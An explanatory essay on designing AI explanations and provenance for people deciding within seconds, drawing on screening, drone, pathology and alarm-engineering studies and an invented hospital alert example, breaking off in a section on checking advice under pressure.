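# Designing AI explanations and provenance that people can use within seconds

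## Decisions made in seconds and what the person deciding needs to know

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an action or judgement, which a person may accept or reject. Airports use these aids to find explosives in baggage, hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting worse, and armed forces use them to match vehicles to missions. A person makes the final decision, usually because the aid makes mistakes that the person can sometimes catch.

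A full account of how an aid reached its recommendation could run to pages, but the person at the screen may have only a few seconds or minutes, much of it spent looking at the bag, the map or the patient. So the designer has to choose a small part of that account to show, and the right choice depends heavily on how long the person has.

### From three seconds to several minutes

Many airports give screeners 15 seconds to judge each X-ray image of a cabin bag. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested professional screeners under this limit, having them click "OK" or "NOT OK" for each image. A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around any area that might hold a bomb. The frame showed where the detector had found something but not why, and the screeners got no other explanation. When there was a bomb, they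 typically answered in a little over three seconds.

The detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs (75%) and drew another 32 frames where there was no bomb, so two frames in five were false. Screeners still found 90% to 93% of the bombs, including most of those the detector missed. But some of the false frames fell on bags that held a knife elsewhere in the image, and screeners who saw these frames missed more knives, by about eight percentage points, than screeners whose false frames all fell on harmless bags. The effect is modest and comes from a single airport, but Huegli and colleagues expect a larger one at a real checkpoint, where prohibited items are far rarer than in the experiment. They recommend that screeners send every framed bag to a second search, which removes the accept-or-reject decision. When people have only three seconds, this may well work better than giving them an explanation.

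With somewhat more time, a person can check part of an AI's recommendation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 simulated missions, with 25 seconds per mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain along the route also mattered. An aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle as Plan A and was right three times in four. Correct decisions took about 11 seconds with the aid, compared with 14 in practice rounds without it. On the more detailed of two displays, a student could notice that the rain symbol on the map was missing from the aid's bar chart, and conclude that the aid had not accounted for rain.

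People do not always use all the information available, though. In a later version of the task, with limits of 24 and 30 seconds, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants call up the fuller display whenever they liked, which took no extra time and added no clutter. Participants called it up on 41% of missions, and more often on those that looked hard.

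A refinery operator who sees pressure rising in a vessel usually has several minutes to decide what to do, as does a doctor warned of possible sepsis (a response to infection that damages the patient's own organs). The operator can review the last hour of readings and ask a colleague outside to check a gauge by eye. The doctor can reopen the chart and examine the patient. With that much time, an explanation can direct people to the evidence, but when they have only three seconds, it more or less has to replace the evidence.

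The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, makes a similar distinction. The committee thinks explanations can directly inform a decision when people have time to work through them. In fast, crowded work, it thinks they mainly help people understand the system for next time, while the decision depends on what the display makes clear right away. The vehicle task is a partial exception, because students used bar charts of the aid's reasoning within 25 seconds.

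### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to monitor the records of 400 patients, 16 of whom deteriorate on a given day. When the model's output for a patient passes a set level, it alerts the only response nurse on duty, who has about 90 seconds to decide whether to go to the bedside. Going means leaving other work, but ignoring a correct alert leaves a patient to get worse with nobody there. For every 1% of the 384 other patients whom the model flags by mistake, the nurse gets about four more alerts a day.

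Suppose an alert arrives at 14:10 for a woman two days out of bowel surgery. The nurse might want to know why the model flagged her. An explanation, meaning information shown with a recommendation about why the system made it, could be as short as "breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since this morning".

The nurse might also wonder whether the breathing rate of 24 is accurate. The data lineage can help answer this. It records where each input came from, when it was measured, and how it was processed. A ward nurse may have counted the breaths at 14:02, a loose chest sensor may have supplied the number, or the software may have filled a gap with a default value.

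The person deciding also needs to know whether this model works well for patients like her. Model provenance is the record of which model produced an output, how its developers made it, and where anyone has validated it by comparing its outputs with what then happened to real patients. The version running in this hospital may have performed well on general medical wards but never been validated on patients who have just had surgery.

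An explanation can accurately describe a model's calculation even when the calculation uses a blood pressure reading from six hours ago. Even if every reading is recent, the model may be unable to assess that patient reliably. A nurse who sees only the explanation cannot catch either problem, because the explanation looks the same with or without it.

Some experimental displays already show people the provenance of data when they make a choice. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* draws on a task in which people search an overhead image for a red circle. Before searching, they choose whether to get a pointer to it from an automated assistant or from a human commander, whose pointer is always accurate but takes five seconds to arrive. A small panel shows the age of the data, the number of sensors, or both. That is very little information,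 but it bears directly on whether the automated pointer is good enough to use instead of waiting five seconds.

### What the person knows about the situation

How much any of this helps the nurse depends on what the nurse already understands about the patient. Researchers usually describe that understanding as situation awareness, which Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides into three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant facts, such as a breathing rate of 24 and falling blood pressure. Comprehension is seeing what the facts mean together, which two days after bowel surgery may well be an infection. Projection is judging what comes next, such as a move to intensive care by evening if nobody treats the patient. Each level builds on the one below it. Endsley names attention and working memory (the few things a person can hold in mind at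 once) as critical limits on this process, and a hurried person is short of both.

Hospital incidents include many failures at each level. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) reviewed 200 reports from a German system where staff anonymously submit mistakes and near misses. They attributed 38% of the incidents to failures of perception, 31.5% to failures of comprehension and 12% to failures of projection, and found no failure of awareness in the rest.

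When perception fails, the person doesn't have a fact they need. In one report, a pump set up for the anaesthetic propofol was delivering remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, and so ran too slowly. The display showed "propofol", but in small type, and nobody noticed the mismatch for hours.

Comprehension fails when a person has the facts available but doesn't understand what they mean. One anaesthetist connected a syringe believing it held remifentanil, as the nurse had seemed to suggest. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and deepening the anaesthesia did not help. The syringe held only saline, and the ampoule of remifentanil was lying next to it.

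A person whose projection fails understands the present well enough but doesn't foresee what comes next. Schulz and colleagues note that this can happen when someone assumes the current trend will continue. The nurse in the invented hospital would make this error by recognising the infection but expecting the patient to stay stable until the evening round.

The order of those percentages is somewhat uncertain. When one failure led to another, the raters recorded only the most basic one, which raises the count for perception. The two raters also agreed on the level in only about two-thirds of cases before discussing them. Still, in more than a third of the reports, somebody had missed or forgotten a fact that an explanation of a model's reasoning would not have supplied.

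The National Academies review cites a scheme that matches a kind of uncertainty to each level. Uncertainty about data (missing, old, conflicting or from an unreliable sensor) belongs to perception, uncertainty about how software combines and classifies the data belongs to comprehension, and uncertainty about forecasts belongs to projection. Lineage information fits the perception level closely, and explanations mostly help with comprehension. Provenance fits projection loosely, by giving some idea of how far to trust the forecast.

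It is unclear how much of this a person in a hurry needs. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report that adapts Endsley's levels to the displays of automated systems, suggests that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons. That seems right for an aid that is almost never wrong. With a less reliable aid, a nurse who reads "go to bed 12, intensive care likely by evening" has nothing to check the instruction against.

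### Accepting and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which makes four outcomes. Chen and colleagues lay them out in the vocabulary of signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit | Miss (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

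Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. (Where there are more than two options, a person can also reject wrong advice and then choose something else that is wrong, which Chen and colleagues count separately as an error.)

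In the vehicle task, the Recommender is right on 75 of 100 missions. Students with the simpler display and no confidence rating had a hit rate of 85% and a correct rejection rate of 72%. At those rates, they would accept about 64 of the 75 right recommendations and reject 18 of the 25 wrong ones, for 82 good decisions. They would wrongly reject 11 recommendations (underreliance) and wrongly accept 7 (overreliance). A student who accepted every recommendation unread would make 75 good decisions, with a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of 0%.

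With the fuller display, the hit rate rose to 91%, while the correct rejection rate barely moved, at 73%. The students made nearly five more good decisions in every 100, almost all by accepting more of the aid's good advice rather than by catching more of its mistakes. Someone who looked only at the total would think the display had helped with both. In the invented hospital, the same pattern would mean more visits to patients who needed one and about as many wasted walks as before.

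Underreliance can be severe among professionals as well. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an earlier checkpoint experiment in which screeners used a detector that raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, was 0.3. The screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets, which is hard to call unreasonable when seven alarms in ten were false. Operators of industrial plants have long had the same trouble with their alarms. Time pressure generally makes people's use of advice worse.

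The hit rate here always describes the person and counts only advice that the person received. Engineers also use the term for the share of real targets that a detector finds (the 75% of bombs, above). The response nurse could score 100% on both measures by going to the bedside for every right alert and declining every wrong one, even on a day when the model raised no alert for five of the 16 patients.

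## Working out how many seconds an explanation can have

The response nurse in the invented hospital has about 90 seconds after each alert, but most of that time goes on things other than reading an explanation. The part left over is the time budget. To work it out, a designer starts from the latest moment at which acting would still help. The designer then subtracts the time the person needs to notice the alert, find the right screen, check the raw data, decide, and act. For the nurse, the sum might look like this:

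| Step | Seconds | Left of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 | 80 |
| Open the patient's record | 10 | 70 |
| Look at the vital signs | 30 | 40 |
| Decide | 10 | 30 |
| Order urgent tests and set off | 15 | 15 |

That leaves 15 seconds for the explanation. This is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest errors in the other entries can change it a lot. A nurse who takes 20% longer over every step uses up all 90 seconds before reading the explanation. And if 75 seconds is the median time for the five steps, half of all responses will leave less than 15 seconds. So a designer should use the times of slower staff on a busy shift. Preferably, those times should come from timing the whole sequence, because people overlap some steps and interrupt others.

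If the sum leaves too little time for an explanation, it would be better to save the ten seconds spent opening the record, by putting the last few hours of vital signs on the alert, than to cut the 30 seconds for checking them. During those 30 seconds, the nurse could notice an implausible sensor reading or see that everything else about the patient looks normal. A good explanation may also shorten the check by sending the nurse straight to the breathing rate, although a nurse who looks only there could miss something else. If there is still no time left, any explanation has to come before or after the decision.

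### Where the deadline comes from

In a chemical plant, an engineer can often calculate the deadline. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how the engineering contractor Amec Foster Wheeler does it. They take the pressure, temperature or level at which the accident would happen, subtract the value at which the alarm sounds, and divide by the rate of change:

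time available = (hazard value − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

Engineers call the result the process safety time. For example, in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester, gas normally leaves a compressor at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. If a cooling failure made the temperature climb by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have (120 − 80) ÷ 4 = 10 minutes. Real faults rarely develop at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check the estimate against a computer simulation of the plant.

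In the time available, the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and do it. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems, recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes when the plant counts the alarm as a safety barrier in its own right. Akintoye and Harrow simulated an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a column, and falling liquid level in the same column. In all three cases, the time available was well below the recommended minimum, and they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety barrier. Plants generally use automatic shutdown systems in such cases.

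By that standard, 90 seconds looks reckless. The comparison is a bit unfair, because ward staff still check on the patient, and a needless visit is far less disruptive than a needless shutdown. But it suggests that a hospital should not count on the alert as its only safeguard.

Under ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms, and IEC 62682, its international counterpart, a team works out each alarm's cause and consequence, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. An article from ISA (2016), the professional society that publishes the American standard, cautions that engineers can estimate human performance but not calculate it. It questions whether a designer could be confident that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms.

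Engineers do not always agree on when to start counting the available time. IEC 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, counts process safety time from the original failure, whereas the formula above counts from the alarm. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for refiners, defines the time left once a reading reaches the shutdown setting separately from process safety time. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, people have misused "process safety time" so badly that the standard's committee is retiring the term.

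A hospital can lose time in the same way. If the model recalculates its scores every five minutes, a patient can get worse for nearly five minutes before the nurse's 90 seconds begin. Designers sometimes also delay an alarm by a few seconds so that a brief blip in a reading does not set it off. ISA (2024) lists these delays among the settings that engineers choose for each alarm. If the deadline is fixed, any such wait leaves the operator less time.

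An earlier warning gives people more time. If the compressor alarm sounded at 70°C instead of 80°C, the operator would have a quarter more time at the same rate of heating. But 70°C is closer to the normal 62°C, so the alarm would also sound more often when nothing was wrong. In the hospital, a lower alert level would catch some patients sooner, but the nurse would also get more false alerts.

Few decisions on a ward have a limit as definite as 120°C. The nurse's 90 seconds depends on how fast this patient is getting worse and how many others are waiting, so a second response nurse might add more time than any change to the screen. Even in plants, the figure may be an estimate. Roche and Summers, in *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, include expert judgement and extrapolation among the ways engineers justify a required response time. A designer should write down where the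 deadline came from, so that other people can challenge it.

### How the risk grows as time runs out

The chance of failure rises gradually as the available time shrinks, but a time budget treats any amount of time as either enough or too little. Specialists in human reliability analysis, who estimate how often people fail at safety-critical tasks, describe the gradual change with time-reliability curves. These plot the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed a fault, or has not yet responded to it, against the time available.

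The best-known curve comes from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method for nuclear power plants. Swain and Guttmann published *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* as a draft in 1980 and added the chapter on diagnosis, which contains the curve, to the final edition in 1983. The standard curve gives a control-room crew a 1 in 10 chance of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30. Each value could be ten times too high or too low. The curve treats failure as certain at one minute, so it is no help in comparing displays for a decision that takes 90 seconds.

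The Human Cognitive Reliability method (HCR), which Hannaman and colleagues developed in 1984 from simulator experiments, does cover decisions this short. It depends on the ratio between the time available, *t*, and the median time that crews take, *T*. For well-practised responses, the chance of not responding in time is:

P = exp(−[(t/T − 0.7) ÷ 0.407]^1.2)

In a worked example, a crew has 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic system fails. The median response time is 25 seconds, which a correction for stress raises to 32. The formula gives a 0.3% chance of the crew not acting in time. That chance would be 1.8% with 64 seconds available, 11% with 48 seconds, and 50% with 32 seconds.

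If the crew also had to read something that added ten seconds to their median time, with the same 79 seconds available, their chance of failure would rise from 0.3% to 2.8%. The nurse is much closer to the limit, with a median time of 75 seconds and 90 seconds available. The formula gives the nurse a 28% chance of running out of time on an alert with no explanation, and a 36% chance with an explanation that takes six seconds to read. HCR comes from nuclear control rooms, so these percentages are not predictions for a hospital, but they show how quickly the risk grows when the usual time is close to the limit.

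The evidence behind both methods is thin. *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, a 2006 report by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), describes the data behind THERP's values as quite sparse and mostly from the 1960s, with Swain and Guttmann using their own judgement to fill the gaps. In the draft handbook, they made modest claims for their probabilities, offering them for comparing arrangements within one plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". A 1983 NRC guide to using the handbook gives estimates of diagnosis errors in the control room as its example of very uncertain data. It suggests repeating the analysis with different values to see whether the conclusion changes, which is good advice for a time budget too.

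HCR covers only the chance that people fail to respond in time, not the chance that they respond promptly to the wrong diagnosis. It would count a nurse who dismissed a correct alert after 20 seconds as having responded. The formula is also very sensitive to the median, and nobody documented where the 25 seconds in the reactor example came from. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024), which draws on Japanese experiments, notes that curves like HCR's depend on the accident and the type of crew. Researchers are still collecting basic timings, including from simulators, as in Jung's *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

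The NRC's 2006 report also objects to using a simple time-reliability curve alone to explain why people fail, since the curve treats time as the cause of every error. Display designers usually want to know why people fail. The curves are a reason to leave some spare time in the time budget, but they cannot show whether a particular explanation helps.

### What reading costs

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of about 238 words a minute, or four words a second, according to a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants (Brysbaert, 2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*). A 25-word explanation therefore takes about six seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the time might range from five to nine seconds. The nurse could only just read 60 words in the 15 seconds available, and would have no time to think about them.

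Reading aloud is slower, at 183 words a minute. If a ward nurse has to read the explanation to the response nurse over the phone, 25 words take about eight seconds. Brysbaert also found no evidence that people have different "gears" for silent reading, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. A hurried nurse is therefore more likely to scan for a familiar word or number and skip the rest than to read the whole explanation at double speed.

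Explanations that people have to reason with can take much longer to use than their word count suggests. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with written rules like those some machine-learning systems produce. The rules set out which foods or medicines suited an alien under various conditions, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants recruited online used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. Each of the six experiments had between 52 and 70 participants, not counting those removed for failing the practice questions.

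Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each extra item in a rule's outcome added about two. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. It might seem helpful to give a complicated condition a name, define it once, and then use the name in the rules. In fact, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts than when the rules spelled out the condition each time. (The text and the results table disagree about whether the food or the medicine version showed a statistically clear effect of extra lines, but the two estimates are close, at 1.0 and 1.2 seconds.)

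Response time also depended on the type of question. Checking a recommendation against the rules took 4 to 16 seconds longer than using the rules to choose one. Working out what would happen if one condition changed took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and people got more of those questions wrong. This is a problem for displays that invite the nurse to ask "would the model still have flagged this patient if her blood pressure were normal?" during a 90-second decision.

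The participants were online workers reasoning about aliens with no deadline, so the exact number of seconds will not carry over to a hospital. Nurses already know what "breathing rate" means and should not need six seconds for it. But an explanation that introduces and defines two new terms, say a "circulation index" and a "recovery phase", could use up most of the 15 seconds. Longer rules had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because people could take the time they needed. Under a deadline, longer rules would presumably lead to more mistakes.

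People can read a chart much faster if the question is narrow enough. In *Glanceable Visualization*, Blascheck, Besançon and colleagues (2018) showed people small charts on a smartwatch and asked which of two values marked with dots was larger. They shortened the display time after three correct answers and lengthened it after each mistake, to find how long people needed to answer correctly about 91% of the time. With randomly chosen values, people needed to see a bar chart for 0.29 seconds, a donut chart (a ring cut into segments) for 0.22 seconds, and a radial bar chart (bars bent into concentric arcs) for 1.8 seconds.

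These times cover only looking at the chart, not thinking and answering after it disappeared. The participants also knew the question in advance, and the dots told them where to look. A nurse has to find the right chart, read its labels and remember what a normal value would be. A glance at a familiar breathing-rate graph therefore probably takes a second or two, which would still be much less time than reading a paragraph about it.

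Age makes some difference, though most of the slowdown is among people aged 75 and over. *Glanceable Data Visualizations for Older Adults* (While, Blascheck and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 24 people aged 65 to 96, who needed 0.31 seconds for the donut chart, 0.49 for the bar chart and 2.2 for the radial bar chart. Those aged 65 to 74 did about as well as the younger group in eight of the nine combinations of chart type and number of values. So age should matter little for hospital staff reading a simple chart, though it could matter for a patient using a monitor at home.

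### The computer's share of the time

The computer also needs time to produce the explanation, and how much depends largely on the method. If the model just adds up weighted inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times its value, which takes almost no extra computation. For a neural network, a basic gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to each input by running once forwards and once backwards through the network. Integrated gradients, a more careful version, repeats this at 20 to 300 points between a neutral starting input and the real one.

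Other methods treat the model as a black box and run it many times on altered inputs. LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one case, uses 5,000 altered cases by default in its standard software. If each run takes a millisecond, running them one at a time takes five seconds. Kernel SHAP estimates each input's contribution by replacing combinations of inputs with values from a set of background cases. With 20 inputs and 100 background patients, its default settings need about 209,000 runs, which would take three and a half minutes at the same speed. Processing many cases at once shortens these times considerably. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids the repeated runs and typically takes milliseconds.

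If a language model writes the explanation, producing more than about four words a second hardly helps, because the nurse cannot read faster than that. The wait before the first word matters much more, especially with models that reason at length before they answer.

Not all of this delay has to come out of the nurse's 15 seconds. The nurse spends the first 20 seconds noticing the alert and opening the record, so a five-second calculation will be ready in time if the computer starts it when it sends the alert. If the computer holds back the alert until the explanation is finished, the nurse loses five of the 90 seconds.

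The background cases, the wording of standard messages and the record of where the model has worked well are the same for every alert, so the hospital can also prepare them in advance. Preparing explanations for all 400 patients, at five seconds each, would take one processor 33 minutes per round, so it makes more sense to do it only for patients whose scores are close to the alert level.

Some automated systems, such as those that approve card payments, have to answer in milliseconds. They can store the inputs and model version with each decision and compute the explanation later if anyone asks for it. Developers can also train a second network to approximate the explanation in a single run, which is fast but adds another source of error.

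Average delays are a poor guide because computers tend to be slowest when many alerts arrive together, which is also when staff are busiest. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Response Time Analysis for Programmable Electronic Alarm Systems* (2018) cover how to show that alarms on ships and offshore structures meet their deadlines under worst-case conditions. A hospital should test its alerts in the same way. The computer should also replace a prepared explanation whenever a new reading arrives. Otherwise the nurse could open an alert at 14:10 and read an explanation based on a breathing rate that was out of date by 14:09.

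## How people use AI advice when they are hurried

In experiments that vary the time available, hurried people change what they do, which a time budget misses because it only allows fewer seconds for the usual steps. They search and check less, and they often let the aid decide more. Sometimes they instead stick to the answer they already had. Which happens depends mostly on when the advice arrives, how good the aid is compared with the hurried person, and whether anyone could check the advice in the time allowed.

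### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) adapted the alien puzzles that Lage and colleagues used to test written rules. Participants used rules and a list of symptoms to choose a medicine for each alien. One medicine was best, another was acceptable but treated fewer symptoms, and the rest were wrong. An AI aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom that led to its choice, which participants could check against the rules. An acceptable medicine earned half a point, so copying the aid every time would have earned an average of about 0.70 points per alien.

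In the second of two experiments, 316 people each worked a single 20-minute shift. Some saw two timers, one for the whole shift and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the number turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Some participants had no AI advice, some saw the advice together with the puzzle, and some had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise. A final group got a random mix of all three.

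| | Score, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that matched the participant's answer. Without timers, the three groups with an aid did not clearly differ in score, speed or overreliance. With timers, their scores were still similar, but people who saw the advice first were much faster and overrelied more.

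People who saw the advice first were probably faster because they only had to check one suggested medicine, whereas people who answered first had to solve the puzzle before the advice could save them any time. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in a shift and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for someone who answered first. Swaroop and colleagues therefore judge that showing the advice first is the better trade of accuracy for time under pressure.

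Overreliance rose by almost half while the score barely moved, partly because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. People who accepted more flawed advice presumably accepted more good advice too. The trade may look worse outside a puzzle. Someone who saw the advice first would accept about seven flawed recommendations per shift, compared with about four for someone who answered first. If the recommendations were drug doses, a hospital might well prefer to treat fewer patients and make fewer of these mistakes.

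The response nurse in the invented hospital cannot judge the patient's condition before seeing the AI's advice, because the alert is the nurse's reason for opening the record. On a routine round, though, the software could ask a ward nurse whether the patient seems to be getting worse before showing the model's score.

People may also keep their hurried habits after the time pressure ends. In the first experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timers, they stayed fast and behaved much the same without them. Practice may explain some of this, since most people get faster at puzzles. But a hospital shouldn't assume that staff will go back to checking carefully as soon as the ward is quiet.

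Getting help at the start can become a disadvantage when people have much more time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read up to seven documents and write an essay defending their decision. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third, or never. The essay score was mostly a count of valid arguments and references to the documents.

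| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The overall reversal is statistically clear, but the individual comparisons are weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start clearly beat only those who got it late, many of whom said they had no time to use it well. With 30 minutes, no two groups clearly differed in essay score. But people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less afterwards, recalling the main idea of about two documents, compared with three for people who never had it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, and a better model might raise the scores of people who rely on it. Writing an essay is also very different from accepting or rejecting an alert. It is more like the situation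 of the doctor who has several minutes to think about a sepsis warning.

### When the aid is better than the hurried person

It makes sense to rely more on an aid if hurry makes people less accurate than the aid. In the alien puzzles, unaided people scored 0.66 without timers, close to the aid's 0.70. With timers they scored 0.51, so following the aid more often was reasonable. Experiments on searching images have differed on whether hurried people rely more on an aid and whether doing so helps.

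In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each luggage X-ray for threats. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid, and some with a less reliable one. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance with or without an aid, but when it came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only the people working alone. Perhaps advice that comes afterwards can correct a rushed inspection without using up any of the 4.5 seconds. In the alien puzzles, by contrast, an aid limited the damage in either order. The X-ray results suggest that the best order for speed is not always the best one for accuracy.

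People using an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This also happened in Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, where people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people working alone worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but not people who had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they were following it without much checking. Even so, they overrode it often enough to do worse than the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

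So the protection came largely from copying the aid, whose accuracy does not depend on how long the person has. The more people copy it, the less their hurry matters. If people only have time to copy, the designer should ask what they are there for. One answer is that they might notice when the aid becomes less accurate. An aid in a laboratory has a fixed error rate, but a hospital model can get much worse when a sensor fails or an unfamiliar kind of patient arrives. A person probably could not catch that in 4.5 seconds. Sending every flagged bag to a second search, as Huegli and colleagues recommended for airports, avoids this problem.

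People don't always copy an aid's advice more when they should. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to inspect each X-ray, with an aid on half of the trials. The aid was right on 85% of bags, and most of its errors were false alarms. Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5 seconds. They were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and the aid did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by hurrying.

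On the standard measure of how well someone separates bags with a threat from bags without one, the aid alone scored 2.59. Averaged over trials with and without the aid, participants with 10 seconds scored 2.81 and those with 5 seconds scored 1.96. The 10-second group did better than the aid and had good reason to discount it, while the 5-second group did worse and could have gained by following it more closely. There was no sign that they did. They saw only a percentage at the end of each block of 60 bags, with no feedback after each bag to show them they had fallen behind the aid.

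Hurried participants mostly made the more dangerous mistake, which was missing a weapon. On bags that held a gun or knife, accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with 5 seconds than with 10, and on harmless bags it was 4 points lower. The experiment's rules probably contributed, because a participant who ran out of time counted as having said "no threat". Many real systems have a similar default, since an unanswered alert usually has the same effect as a dismissed one.

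Rieger and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which people under much tighter time limits followed a highly reliable aid more, which reduced the harm from hurry. They suggest that those limits may have left people no choice but to rely on the aid. Under moderate time pressure, people may still try to do the job themselves and do it badly, without relying more on the aid.

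### Which part of the decision loses time

When people answer a question before seeing AI advice, time pressure can affect their first answer or their decision about whether to change it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each decision separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI's suggestion, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

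That looks like the opposite of the result in the alien puzzles, but both make sense. A hurried person's quickest option is to accept the advice if it comes first, or to keep their own answer if they have already given one. Changing that answer takes time to read the advice, notice the disagreement and decide who is right. Participants in Cao's experiments generally kept their first answers anyway. A short deadline seems to favour whatever answer is already there, and the designer largely decides whether that is the aid's or the person's.

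An experiment with practising specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Because of the two-week gap, in practice the participants saw the AI's advice before forming their own estimate in the second session.

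Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would move to about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it. Part of this small increase may not be due to the AI, because hurried first estimates were less accurate, and people would move further from a less accurate estimate on a second look even without an AI.

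Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, this difference is tentative. The 7% also understates how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the 280 assessments include those where the AI was right. Nobody re-estimated the images without the AI, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

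The AI still helped on average. The typical error fell from 15.3 points alone to 12.2 with the AI for hurried participants, and from 13.6 to 11.7 for unhurried ones. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the aid worked well under pressure, and might miss the cases where it led a pathologist to a large error.

### Whether a hurried person can check the advice

An explanation helps people reject bad advice only if it gives them something to check. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task that offers almost nothing to check and that people typically get right about 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The verdict was right on half of the 24 reviews.

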